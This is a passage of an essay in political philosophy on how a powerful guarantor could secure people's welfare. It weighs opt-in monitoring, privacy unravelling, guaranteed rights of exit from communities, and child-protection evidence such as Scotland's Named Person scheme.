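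When someone resists a contract she signed earlier, it isn't obvious whether her earlier or her current wishes should count morally. If she can no longer make decisions, her earlier wishes may be the best guide. But *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that these contracts are usually meant to apply when the patient is probably still legally competent, so she may simply have changed her mind. A guarantor could compromise by letting her cancel with a month's notice, which is long enough for a bad evening to pass but not for every episode of mania to end.

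Patients with bipolar disorder can often describe their warning signs because the illness tends to return. Someone who has never had a crisis has much less experience to draw on.

### Whether people join freely

People can freely agree to monitoring only if life without it is tolerable. A man who will go hungry unless he accepts a microphone in his kitchen has little choice, like the American mother whose caseworker reviewed her groceries. The rich could stay out, so the guarantee would take privacy mostly from the poor. An unconditional income would help, because people with enough to live on could refuse monitoring and lose only the extra protection.

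The guarantor can also influence people's choices by deciding what happens if they do nothing. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation was 49 per cent when employees had to sign up and 86 per cent when they were enrolled automatically. If people below the welfare floor behaved the same way, a guarantee they had to sign up for would miss 408,000 of the 800,000, and one that enrolled them automatically but let them leave would miss 112,000.

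About 40 per cent of American private industry workers are in retirement plans with automatic enrolment, according to NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving*. The lasting effect on savings is smaller than early results suggested, partly because employees often change jobs and withdraw much of the money when they leave (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024, *Smaller than We Thought?*). Laibson and Beshears (2024), summarising this research, put the long-run gain from automatic enrolment at 0.6 per cent of income. Some plans also raised contributions automatically, but only 39 per cent of the workers affected accepted the first increase. Membership of a welfare guarantee might lapse similarly when people move house or replace a device.

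The default seems to have determined whether at least 37 in every 100 employees at the company Madrian and Shea studied joined its pension plan. If the same were true of a worldwide guarantee, the guarantor would be monitoring about 3 billion people only because they had not objected. I don't think their silence amounts to consent. A worker who discovers that she has been enrolled in a pension plan can stop contributing, but a person who discovers that she has been monitored can't erase what the guarantor has already learned about her.

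Silence may still be some evidence of what people want. In a 2003 experiment on organ donation, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found that 42 per cent of people agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, 82 per cent when they had to opt out, and 79 per cent when they had to choose with no default. The opt-out rule came much closer than the opt-in rule to people's considered answers, at least for a hypothetical decision that would require nothing of them while they lived. A guarantor could also set no default and ask everyone for a yes or no. A yes would then be real consent, but this approach would leave out people who don't answer or can't consent.

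### Unravelling

Even if everyone chooses freely, some people's choices can put pressure on others. Suppose ten people have conditions scored from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), and each can prove their score at no cost. An employer can't tell the silent ones apart, so it treats each of them as average for the silent group. Anyone who scores above that average gains by disclosing, which lowers the average for those who remain:

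| Scores still silent | Their average | Who discloses next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Eventually only the person with the worst score stays silent, and the employer knows that score too. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, about sellers who know the quality of their goods. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, applied it to personal data. His examples include the insurer Progressive, which gave drivers up to 25 per cent off if they let a device record how they drove. Peppet expected that people who refused such devices would eventually look like bad drivers. He concluded that giving people control over their information does little to protect them, because others can press them to disclose it.

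A welfare guarantee could start the same process if employers, insurers or partners could demand proof of enrolment or see a member's record. A landlord might prefer tenants who could show ten years without an alarm, since that would be excellent evidence of health and a calm home. A woman might wonder why her new boyfriend refused to join. Peppet quotes an executive whose company was installing iris scanners in León, Mexico. The executive expected everyone to sign up because "opting out does not help" once masses of people have joined.

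People could also feel pressure to stay out. If mainly people in trouble joined, membership would be seen as a sign of trouble, and healthy people would stay out to avoid giving that impression. A Ulysses contract is an obvious example, since anyone who sees one can infer that the signer expects another crisis.

Unravelling stops early if disclosure is burdensome, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) explains. In the example, if proving a score is as burdensome as losing one point, the people who score 1 to 3 stay silent. If it is as burdensome as losing two points, everyone from 1 to 5 does. A strong dislike of monitoring would count as such a burden. Social norms can also limit unravelling. Peppet cites a study of colleges that made it optional to submit scores from the SAT, an American entrance exam. Black and female applicants were more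 likely to withhold even reasonable scores, perhaps because many of them thought the test unfair. He doubts that norms would protect information with much economic value.

Peppet thinks the law is most effective when it forbids people to use the information. If a law only stops employers from asking, applicants with favorable information will volunteer it. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 therefore bars health insurers from using genetic test results, even when customers want to share them. A similar law could protect members and non-members of a welfare guarantee from employers and insurers, but it could hardly stop a husband from drawing conclusions about his wife.

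### Enrolment that nobody can prove

Unravelling also fails when a person may have no evidence and can't prove that she has none. Others then can't tell whether she is silent because she has something to hide or because she has nothing to show. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes this as a common result in models with these conditions.

Peppet mentions a proposal by James Miller and Lixin Gao for politicians to encrypt their diaries so that even they could not read them while they lived. Nobody could then hold it against them if they didn't hand the diaries over. A guarantor could design enrolment the same way. It could put identical sealed devices in every home, let each person join or leave in private, and issue no receipts or records. If an employer asked for proof either way, no applicant could supply it.

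The secret ballot protects against vote-buying because voters can't prove how they voted. Estonia lets people who vote online vote again and counts only the last vote, so someone who voted with a bullying relative in the room can change their vote later. A guarantor could also let members change a choice they made under pressure.

The secrecy would be imperfect. Neighbours would notice when help arrived, and a member could prove enrolment by faking a collapse in front of an insurer's agent. Insurers could also ignore the guarantor's devices and offer their own, as Progressive did. People who refused monitoring would still have a sealed microphone at home and would have to trust that it was off.

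### What members reveal about everyone else

Members can expose people who never joined, most simply by living with them. If half of all adults joined at random, a non-member living with two other adults would have a 75 per cent chance of sharing a home with a member, and a listening device meant for that member would also pick up everyone else in the home.

Members' data also helps the guarantor draw conclusions about other people. Economists call this a data externality, because some of the harm falls on people other than the one who shared the data. In *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*, Kasy imagines an employer that would reject job applicants who expect to have children. The employer asks applicants whether they do, and they all answer because differential privacy assures each of them that her own answer won't affect her. The employer then learns which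 publicly visible facts predict parenthood and uses them to turn future parents away. The applicants would have done better if they had all refused to answer.

In Kasy's notation, Y is the private fact, X is what anyone can see about a person, and β is the pattern that connects them:

Ŷ = X · β

A guarantor could learn β from members, who supply both X and Y. It could then estimate a non-member's Y from her X, such as her shopping or electricity use. Refusing to join protects her only to the extent that X is hidden or predicts Y badly.

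This also gives people less reason to refuse. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows that when other people's data already reveal information about a user, she has less to gain from protecting her own, so people share too much data and sell it for too little. VoxEU's *Can we have too much data* describes an extreme case in which two users are so alike that each one's data reveal almost everything about the other. A platform can then buy both users' data for almost nothing, even though both care about privacy.

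How much members' data reveal about a non-member depends on how closely their lives are related. In *The Economics of Social Data* (2020), if everyone shares the same underlying trait, a large group's data reveal nearly as much about a person outside the group as they would if her own data were included, but if people's traits are independent, the group's data reveal nothing about her. A flood is close to the first case, because if most members in a street have no clean water, the guarantor can send a tanker for everybody without monitoring the rest. Captivity is closer to the second, because the neighbours' comfortable lives are no evidence of whether a woman is locked in a back room. Members' data may therefore expose many ordinary non-members and still do little to help find her.

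*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends remedies that target inference, such as forbidding certain uses of the data, because the harm comes from inference. A guarantor could promise never to estimate the condition of anyone who had not joined, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether it kept that promise. Kasy proposes instead that groups decide together what others may learn from their data, perhaps through a council of citizens chosen by lottery. This fits the problem better than individual consent, but it loses much of an opt-in guarantee's appeal to liberals, because the council could overrule someone who did not want to take part.

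### Joining in time

An opt-in guarantee suits a hermit well. He can refuse monitoring, and nobody will mistake his contentment for misery and intervene. If he worries about breaking a leg in the snow, he can carry an alarm.

The spender has to join before he loses his money. Gamblers in Britain can already ban themselves from all licensed gambling websites for at least six months through a scheme called GAMSTOP, and they can't cancel early. A Ulysses contract with a guarantor could also cover casinos and reckless loans. It would suit someone who has ruined himself before and knows the signs. But he is probably competent when he places a bet, so the objection to enforcing old wishes against a competent adult applies fully to him. Someone who falls for fraud for the first time would have had no reason to sign such a contract beforehand.

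An opt-in guarantee does not help a captive if her captors control the alarm, answer the enrolment question for her or cancel her membership. If she joined before they took her, the guarantor could still find her, provided it accepted cancellations only from members who were alone. If enrolment were secret, a woman whose husband lets her visit a clinic could join there in a few private minutes without his finding out. Someone held captive since childhood and never left alone would have neither opportunity.

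If nearly everyone else joined, say 99 per cent of the world, the guarantor might look for her among the remaining 80 million people instead of all 8 billion. But the hermit would be among them too, and if the guarantor investigated people because they had refused monitoring, it would no longer be letting them refuse.

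## A guaranteed right to leave

Under an exit guarantee, the guarantor would enforce everyone's right to leave any community or relationship, and would give them somewhere to go and the means to get there. An opt-in guarantee can't reach a captive who never gets a private moment to join, but under an exit guarantee the guarantor would go to her and offer to take her away. Otherwise it would let communities live as they liked, without checking on the welfare of the people inside them.

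### Utopias and islands

Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with a thought experiment about leaving. You can create any world you like, with any inhabitants, but each inhabitant can also create a world and move to it. If you make yourself emperor, your subjects will leave for worlds without you. A world lasts only if none of its members can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in.

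Nozick thought the nearest real equivalent to his thought experiment was a framework of many communities that people may found, join and leave. Communities within this libertarian framework need not be libertarian themselves. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that one might be a commune and another might make a form of worship central to public life. In the thought experiment, people know every alternative and can move without difficulty or expense, but a real community may keep its members ignorant so that they stay. Nozick asked how anyone would then enforce freedom of movement, but didn't answer. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* notes that he wanted children to learn what else the world offers, but left the details open.

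According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick still held in 2001 that a society may use coercion to enforce only an "ethics of respect", made up of negative rights. That would forbid a community from stopping members who want to leave, but it wouldn't require anyone to pay for their travel, so an exit guarantee goes further than he did.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas demands even less of communities in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the sea in this metaphor is a liberal society and the islands are associations that people create and move between. Each association makes its own rules, and nobody rules them all. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, quotes Kukathas as calling the right to leave the individual's "only fundamental right".

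Kukathas would forbid slavery and physical coercion, but he would not require an island to value freedom or teach its members to choose. He admits that this leaves children and other vulnerable people "at the mercy of their groups", some of which practise female genital mutilation. Baccarini and Perhat report in *Living According to Conscience* (2021) that he accepts this because he doesn't want states to decide what is right in a society that disagrees about it.

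Scott Alexander's version keeps a central authority. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, a wizard offers new islands to any like-minded group large enough to support itself. Some groups ban sexual deviancy, others abolish business regulation, and a group of dieters forbids open boxes of donuts. A united government, UniGov, stops communities from invading or polluting one another and from broadcasting to people who don't want to listen.

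UniGov also enforces freedom of movement. A daughter of conservative Christians who is an atheist and a lesbian can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket to another island. If anyone tries to stop her or threatens her family, UniGov burns their city. Alexander thinks this is not enough for children, who may not know that they can escape or may feel that leaving would betray their parents. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing, and its representatives teach every child about the other communities and how to ask to leave. The list they give children always begins with UniGov's capital, which admits anyone.

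UniGov needs an embassy everyone can get to, a teacher for every child and an army that can defeat any community. It therefore already has much of the reach of a guarantor, even though Alexander says it does very little.

### What makes an exit real

Kukathas holds that people are free to leave as long as nobody physically restrains them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* points out that this view would count a wife as free to go even if her husband torments her, she has no money and the outside world terrifies her. The political theorist William Galston argues that a right to leave is meaningful only if people know that alternatives exist, can assess them, are free of brainwashing and are able to take part in another way of life. An exit guarantee also has to provide a destination, transport and protection from reprisals.

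Two hypothetical cases show why knowledge matters. Kukathas imagines Fatima, a wife and mother in a village who has never wanted to be anything else. He counts her as free even if she doesn't know that she could leave. Baccarini and Perhat reply with Meliha, who hates the same kind of life but is trapped in it, though nobody coerces her, because she doesn't know that there is any other. Even if she learned of other communities, they add, she would probably die on the journey, and if she survived, she wouldn't know how to support herself.

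When critics object to what people lose by leaving, Kukathas replies that every choice involves some loss. An employer who raises your pay makes quitting more expensive but does you no wrong. Baccarini and Perhat answer that Meliha's community has itself made all her alternatives miserable. This seems right, because a pay rise makes staying better, whereas keeping a girl out of school makes leaving worse.

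People who leave also need a place that will take them. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes how a group could ostracise one family, along with anyone who refused to shun them. Each member would only be choosing whom to associate with, but the family would have no one to associate with. If every island may refuse newcomers, an exit guarantee needs at least one place that must accept them, like Alexander's capital.

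Lack of money can also keep people from leaving. Hutterites, a Christian group, hold their property in common, so a member who leaves after forty years of work may own nothing. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give expelled members a share of their colony's assets. A guarantor could pay for a leaver's new start with its own money, which would avoid breaking up the colony.

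Leaving an abusive partner can be very dangerous. In 2003 Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues compared 220 American women whose partners had killed them with 343 women whose partners had abused but not killed them. The odds of being killed were more than three times as high for women who had separated from a partner after living together, and about nine times as high if the partner was also highly controlling. Some of these women may have left because the violence was already getting worse, so leaving may not explain the whole difference. Still, a guarantor that gave a woman a ticket and no other help might put her life at risk.

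More help can make leaving safer. In 1999, Cris Sullivan and Deborah Bybee reported on a trial of 278 women who had just left a shelter in Michigan. Half of them worked for ten weeks with an advocate who helped them find housing, work and legal advice. Over the next two years, about one in four of this group suffered no further violence, compared with one in ten of the others. This is a large difference for ten weeks' work, but most of the women with an advocate still suffered violence, so a guarantor would have to protect people long after they left.

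People who leave closed religious communities often struggle too. In *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, Ben-Porath (2010) describes the "lost boys" of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints (FLDS), a polygamous American sect. Some had left by choice, and many of them went through unemployment, drug abuse and isolation. She suspects that boys who heard about this became less willing to leave. She recommends "entrance paths", which would help adults who have left find work and a place in civic life, much like the help legal immigrants receive. This should appeal to liberals because it can be provided without entering the community, though it can only help people who have already got out.

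### Okin's objection and Kukathas's answer

The philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought the right to leave "trumps any group right" (quoted by Ben-Porath). But in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she argued that those who need it most are often least able to use it. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn that a good woman obeys. This treatment gives a woman reason to leave, but it also deprives her of the skills, money and confidence to do so.

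In *Multiculturalism and Feminism*, Cannold explains that Okin wanted liberal states to tolerate discrimination within a group only if its women had "realistic rights of exit". Cannold adds that even these rights aren't enough, because a culture also shapes what women think they are entitled to.

Fagan supports Okin's side with Sawitri Saharso's research on abused wives in the Hindustani community of the Netherlands. These women can divorce under the same law as anyone else, but many grew up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally and that only marriage makes her a mature woman. Their parents may also refuse to take them back because of the disgrace. Fagan argues that for some of these women leaving would mean becoming a different person. A guarantor can't make that change for them, though it can lift a ban or protect them from their husbands' revenge.

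In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (2001), Kukathas agrees with Okin that feminism and the toleration of cultures are in tension. His later chapter *Exit, freedom, and gender* (2012) opens with an 1899 letter by Raden Adjeng Kartini, a young Javanese noblewoman who felt she could break with the old traditions but not with the parents she loved.

The law thesis *Claves para superar las deficiencias del principio de salida simple* (Martínez Vera, 2013) summarises the chapter's reply, in which Kukathas argues that the worse a woman's situation is, the stronger her incentive to leave. He wants the state to intervene only as a last resort, because it may make things worse, and he expects lasting change to come from within the group. He also says that people who leave must have somewhere to go.

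The point about incentives doesn't answer Okin, because oppression can make leaving so much harder that a woman is less likely to go, even though she has more reason to. A husband who starts beating his wife, for example, may also take away her passport and savings. Kukathas's distrust of the state is a better argument, since a power that can enter any community to rescue women can also enter to crush a minority. But that argument counts against every guarantor, including one that enforces only the right to leave.

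Many women want neither to leave nor to have the police intervene. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that neither option usually meets the needs of women and girls in minority groups. Jailing a woman's relatives, for example, may leave her poorer and more distressed. Okin thought that women should have both a way out and a real say in how their communities work.

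### What leaving does to those who stay

Zucker traces the emphasis on exit to the economics of markets, where dissatisfied customers go elsewhere. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit from voice, which means staying and trying to change things. He had noticed that Nigeria's state railway remained bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost its loudest critics and could rely on public money to cover its losses.

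An exit guarantee could affect an oppressive community in the same way. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 adults want reform, and 60 of them leave. Reformers fall from 10 per cent of the adults to about 4 per cent. That may make life worse for those who remain, such as a woman who stays because she won't abandon her mother.

Alexander expects the reverse, that oppressors will improve conditions when their workers can leave for a better factory nearby. Hirschman also acknowledged that a credible threat to leave can make people's complaints more effective. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the leaders want people to stay. Factory owners need workers, but the FLDS leader Warren Jeffs sent some of the lost boys away, because polygamy works only if there are fewer young men than young women.

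### One private offer a year

Guaranteeing a right to leave requires much less monitoring than guaranteeing welfare. Suppose an official meets privately with each adult in a community of 1,000 adults for half an hour once a year, and offers to take them away that day. The meetings would take 500 hours a year. Watching the same people continuously would take 8.76 million person-hours, about 17,500 times as much. Annual meetings with all of the world's nearly 6 billion adults would be full-time work for roughly 1.6 million people.

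The drawback of annual meetings is that someone newly held captive waits six months on average for the next one, and may wait a year. Monthly meetings would cut the average wait to about two weeks and still take less than a thousandth of the time that continuous observation does. But these figures assume that the captive accepts the first offer. If fear or loyalty leaves her only a one in five chance of accepting at each annual meeting, she will need five meetings on average, and her expected wait is four and a half years.

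The meeting would have to be compulsory, because otherwise a captive's captors would decline it for her. The hermit would also have to come to his door once a year and say no. That would take a minute, and he would lose almost no privacy because nobody would ask whether he was cold or happy.

The guarantor would also need a list of everyone who lived in each community. Captors could keep a woman off it by hiding her birth or smuggling her in, and the rulers of a hell polis could keep its whole population off it. The official might ask at each meeting whether anyone was missing. If 20 neighbours knew about a hidden woman and each had a 10 per cent chance of mentioning her, the chance that at least one would do so would be 88 per cent. If only two people knew, it would be 19 per cent. Officials would find many captives this way without using sensors, but they would also be asking residents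 to inform on their neighbours every year, which liberals have good reason to dislike.

### Who makes the offer, and what if the gates are shut

The person who conducts the meeting matters a great deal. A local official may be related to the captor, and a stranger may not speak the captive's language. A superintelligence could speak every language and keep the captive's answer secret, but it might also be able to persuade half the community to leave. A fixed script would limit its influence, although someone would still have to decide which alternative to mention first. Former members might be the most helpful, since they know what leaving is like, but the leaders would probably see them as enemies.

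Whoever makes the offer should make it to everyone, so that a husband can't punish his wife for asking to hear it. A woman who accepts must be able to leave straight from the meeting, without going home to pack. If she has children, she may refuse to go unless they can come too.

Even a polite visitor interferes with the community. Under Alexander's proposal, each community decides how much it hears from outside, but a teacher still comes to tell its children about the alternatives. Under an exit guarantee, a sect cannot prevent its members from ever hearing of another way of life. Ben-Porath warns that strong exit rights can destroy traditional ways of life and harm people whose wellbeing depends on belonging to them. Her warning concerns compulsory lessons in autonomy and changes to property law, and a teacher's visit of half an hour a year would probably do less damage.

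If a community refuses entry, the guarantor can't accept the refusal, since the communities with the most to hide would be the first to refuse. Burning the city, as UniGov would, punishes captives along with their captors. The guarantor could start with fines or a trade embargo, but it must be able to enter by force if those fail.

A 2008 raid in Texas shows how badly this can go. Officials entered an FLDS ranch after a caller told a shelter that she was a teenage wife whose husband was beating her. They took away 439 children and young women, some against their will. Police came to believe that the caller was a woman in Colorado with no connection to the ranch. Within two months the state's supreme court ruled the mass removal unjustified, and nearly everyone went home. But the abuse was real, and in 2011 a Texas jury sentenced Jeffs, who was already in custody at the time of the raid, to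 life in prison for sexually assaulting two girls he had taken as wives.

Private meetings might have identified people who wanted to leave without removing women who wanted to stay. But they would not have ended the need for force, because the sect could have refused to let the officials in. An exit guarantee therefore needs every power that a welfare guarantee does, including the power to shield people and take them out, except the power to override people's choices about their own lives.

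No one could leave the guarantor itself. The encyclopedia article on freedom of association notes that a person who leaves one state always ends up in another. With a single guarantor, there would be nowhere else to go, so Sparrow could say that people would be free to leave every master except the most powerful one.

### Whether exit is a floor

Let S be how well someone will do by staying, L how well they will do by leaving, and F the floor. A welfare guarantee promises that people's actual condition will be at least F, whatever they choose. An exit guarantee promises only that:

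L ≥ F

Suppose the floor F is 5, and a woman's welfare is 2 where she is but would be 6 if she left. If she stays out of love for her parents, her welfare remains at 2 even though the guarantor has kept its promise. So an exit guarantee is a floor if society measures people's options, but not if it measures their welfare.

A floor of options still requires a decent place for people to go. Alexander's capital would have to offer housing, food and medical care, or L would fall below F for people who arrived with nothing. The guarantor could give everyone there an unconditional income and free services without monitoring anyone. But some residents would still fall below the floor, and the guarantor would have nowhere better to send them.

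The spender is a difficult case because nobody is holding him where he is. He could move to an island that bans gambling, as Alexander's dieters moved away from donuts. But a guaranteed right to leave would also give him a free ticket back to the casinos whenever the urge returned. Requiring a month's notice before leaving would protect him, but it would also keep a captive with her captors for another month.

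Liberals may see it as a strength that a right to leave guarantees only an option. The guarantor never has to decide whether a life is good enough, so it can't mistake a contented hermit for a miserable one. This approach also allows for the possibility that the woman at 2 knows something about her own life that the scale leaves out. Welfarists, who judge arrangements by how well people's lives go, will reply that she is suffering whether or not she chose it, and that some people refuse help because misery has led them to expect nothing better.

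If few people left, that wouldn't show that those who stayed were content. Alexander himself doubts that many people would use exit rights. Americans can easily move to another state or, with more trouble, to Canada, but few do so for political reasons, because they have homes, jobs and friends. If 990 of 1,000 adults say no each year when asked whether they want to leave, some are happy, some are afraid and some can't bear to leave their families, but the guarantor gets the same answer from all of them.

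Kukathas counts Fatima as free even if she has never heard of another life. The annual offer would at least make her freedom more meaningful, because after a few meetings she would have heard of several. Liberals would then have a much better reason to leave her alone, but a welfarist would still want to know how well she was doing.

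## People who can neither ask for help nor leave

An official who offers everyone a way out once a year can do little for a baby, who won't understand the offer. An adult with advanced dementia may not understand it either. Scott Alexander's travelling teachers could tell a ten-year-old about other communities, but not a two-year-old. A hidden captive never meets the official, and a digital mind may depend entirely on the owner of the computer it runs on. Money does little for any of them because someone else would collect it, and someone else would also have to consent to monitoring on their behalf.

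Usually the same person controls most of the evidence of how they are doing:

| Person or mind | Signs of trouble | Who controls the signs |
|---|---|---|
| Young child | Crying, injuries, weight loss, missed check-ups | The parents, until another adult sees the child |
| Adult who has lost mental capacity | Bedsores, fear of a carer, unpaid bills | The carers, who may also handle money and visitors |
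| Hidden captive | Noise, extra food and water, an unexplained absence | The captors |
| Digital mind, if it can suffer | The contents of its memory, the computing power it uses | The computer's owner, who may also be able to edit what the mind says |

### What child protection finds and misses

Governments already search for children in trouble. American agencies received about 4.4 million referrals alleging child abuse or neglect in 2024 and followed up 47 per cent of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a critical blog post on the latest federal figures. About 1 American child in 25 was the subject of an investigation or a milder "alternative response" that year. Agencies concluded that 15.8 per cent of these children were victims and that the allegations about 56.2 per cent were unsubstantiated. Most of the others either received the alternative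 response, which reaches no verdict, or had no allegation made about them.

The numbers are much larger over a whole childhood. Hyunil Kim and colleagues estimated in 2017 that agencies investigate 37 per cent of American children before they turn 18. WashU's *1 in 3 children investigated for abuse/neglect by 18* puts that share at about three times the rate of confirmed maltreatment. Duplicate records can inflate such estimates. Emily Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues instead followed the children born in California in 1999 and found that, by 18, agencies had investigated 26 per cent and confirmed maltreatment for about 10 per cent.

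An unsubstantiated report of child abuse may still be true, because babies can't describe what happened and adults lie. Child Welfare Monitor cites research in which a report alone predicted a child's later problems almost as well as a substantiated report did. Whether a report is substantiated also depends on where the child lives. Maine confirmed 15.4 victims per 1,000 children in 2024 and New Jersey 1.2, and it is hard to believe that children in Maine are really 13 times as likely to be abused.

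The best national evidence on missed cases is old. For a government study in 2005 and 2006, Andrea Sedlak and colleagues asked teachers, doctors, police officers and other professionals in 122 counties about maltreated children they had encountered. Child protection agencies had investigated only 32 per cent of the children who had demonstrably been harmed. The study could not include children whom no professional had noticed. Kim's estimate, based on records from 2003 to 2014, covers roughly the same period. Agencies were then investigating more than a third of all children, yet they missed about two-thirds of the harmed children whom professionals knew about.

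Agencies can't easily tell whether they are getting better. Finkelhor and Saito (2026), in *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024*, find the long fall in confirmed cases encouraging. They answer the worry that people have become less willing to report by pointing out that reports have risen. Child Welfare Monitor replies that agencies have become more reluctant to act, citing a fall in the share of referrals they take up from 57.6 per cent in 2017. Even deaths are hard to count. The Child Welfare League of America (CWLA, 2026) gives 1,979 deaths from maltreatment in 2023 and 1,773 in 2024, but according to Child Welfare Monitor the fall in five states was larger than the national decline, and all five acknowledged changes or errors in their counting.

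Most reports of child maltreatment come from people outside the family, and professionals made 70.9 per cent of them in 2023, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023*. When the pandemic kept many children at home in 2020, referrals fell sharply, but the share of investigated children found to be victims rose only from 16.7 to 17.6 per cent. If the lost referrals had been mostly false alarms, that share should have risen much more, so agencies presumably missed many real victims. Teachers do not see very young children either, and 32 per cent of the victims confirmed in 2024 were under four.

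Some states have chosen to stop accepting anonymous child-welfare reports, to protect families from malicious or frivolous ones. After Texas and Arkansas did this, referrals fell by about 6 per cent in Texas and 10 per cent in Arkansas. Nobody knows how many of the missing reports would have been about children in danger.

If a guarantor put listening devices only in the homes of families that agreed to them, parents who maltreat their children would have the best reason to refuse. Figures from the National Criminal Justice Training Center suggest that one or both parents were responsible for the maltreatment of about nine victims in ten. If the guarantor instead made the devices compulsory in homes with children until the children turned 18, it would spare adults without children but monitor every new citizen for the first 18 years of life.

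### Scotland's Named Person scheme

Child protection usually starts with a suspicion of harm. In 2014 the Scottish Parliament passed an act that would have given every child an official, called a named person, without waiting for such a suspicion. This would usually have been a health visitor for a young child and a senior teacher for a pupil. Hale, Reed and Hodge (2016) explain in *The Christian Institute and others v The Lord Advocate* that the named person could advise the child or parents, help them get services, and raise concerns with other public bodies. Parents could decline the advice, but they could not stop a named person from being appointed for their child.

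The scheme depended on sharing information. The Scottish Government said that officials could already share it when a child was at significant risk of harm, but that named persons also needed to hear about "less critical concerns" to get a full picture. Under the act, a public body had to tell the named person's service anything it considered likely to be relevant and thought it ought to pass on, unless this would prejudice a criminal case. These bodies included the police, the ambulance service and the national sports council.

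Pooling small concerns is a sensible way to find hidden trouble. A teacher may know that a girl is often tired, a doctor that she has missed two appointments, and a police officer that neighbours have complained about shouting. Each might reasonably not act on that fact alone. The government's draft guidance stated that several minor signs together could amount to a child protection issue.

Officials were to assess wellbeing by eight indicators, which the guidance explained roughly as follows:

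- Safe: protected from abuse, neglect and other harm.
- Healthy: in the best physical and mental health the child can attain, with access to care.
- Achieving: supported in learning and in gaining skills and confidence.
- Nurtured: living in a caring family or, failing that, in suitable care.
- Active: able to play and take part in sport.
- Respected: listened to when others make decisions about the child.
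- Responsible: encouraged to play an active part at home and school, with supervision where necessary.
- Included: accepted in the community and helped to overcome inequalities.

This resembles a floor of capabilities, but the act never set a level that counted as enough. A child had a "wellbeing need" if "any matter" was harming the child's wellbeing or risked harming it. The judges called some indicators "notably vague" and gave "achieving" and "included" as examples.

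Using eight indicators also makes a child more likely to fall short on at least one. If the chance of falling short were 10 per cent on each, and the chances were independent, the chance of falling short on at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent. In practice the figure would be lower, because the same children would often fall short on several. But a guarantor that enforced a floor on many measures at once could still find a large share of ordinary families below it.

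### What the Supreme Court accepted and rejected

Four charities and three parents challenged the act. They lost twice in the Scottish courts, but in July 2016 the UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed their appeal.

The judges were much more favourable to the scheme than this result suggests. They called its aim "unquestionably legitimate and benign". The challengers had argued that the state should appoint a named person only if the parents agreed or the child was at risk of significant harm. The judges rejected this because it would leave less room to help early and coordinate services. They also thought that offering advice and support wouldn't normally interfere with anyone's rights. The act didn't change the tests for compulsion. To remove a child under an emergency order, for example, officials would still need reasonable grounds to suspect that the child was likely to suffer significant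 harm.

The judges rejected the sharing of information. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, and any interference must be "in accordance with the law". This means that people must be able to find out what the rules are, and the rules must protect them from arbitrary decisions. The Scottish rules failed on both counts. To understand them, a reader had to compare the 2014 act with the Data Protection Act and work out which prevailed. An official could also tell many public bodies about a girl's pregnancy or contraception without her or her parents ever learning that the information had been shared.

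Hale and colleagues expected sharing to be disproportionate in many cases, though they did not find that it would breach the Convention in every case. They wanted binding rules on when officials must ask for consent and when they must tell the family. They accepted some exceptions, such as where asking the parents might harm the child.

They also worried that parents would think they had to accept the help, and that officials would treat a refusal as evidence of risk. The draft guidance gave them some reason to worry, since it said early compulsion could help ensure that families complied. A guarantor of a welfare floor might also mistake a refusal for evidence of risk when someone turned its visitors away.

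A superintelligent guarantor could meet several of the court's objections by publishing clear rules, logging every disclosure and telling families what it had shared. But telling a violent father that a nurse has reported his son's bruises may endanger the boy, so the guarantor would have to hide some of its monitoring from the families it most suspected. The judgment also gives a reason to distrust a single standard for childhood. Within limits, the judges wrote, "families must be left to bring up their children in their own way", because different upbringings produce different people. Thousands of teachers would disagree about what "achieving" means, but a single guarantor might apply the same idea of it to every child on Earth.

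The Scottish Government tried to repair the scheme with a new bill in 2017, and appointed a panel to write an information-sharing code that lawyers, parents and children could all use. The panel concluded that no single statutory code could do everything the government wanted. In September 2019 the deputy first minister, John Swinney, dropped the compulsory scheme. He told the Scottish Parliament, in *Getting it right for every child*, that voluntary schemes would continue where councils and health boards wanted to provide them "and parents wish to use them". The *Children (Care and Justice) (Scotland) Act 2024* repealed the relevant parts of the law from 5 May 2025. According to the act's *Explanatory Notes*, they had never come into force.

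Scotland therefore never learned whether a lower threshold would find more children in trouble. The draft guidance praised a pilot that began in the Highlands in 2006. After it began, officials referred fewer children for possible compulsory measures and put fewer on the child protection register. That could mean early help worked, or officials were overlooking more cases. The voluntary version removes most of the objections to the scheme, but parents who are hurting a child can decline it.

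### Adults who have lost capacity

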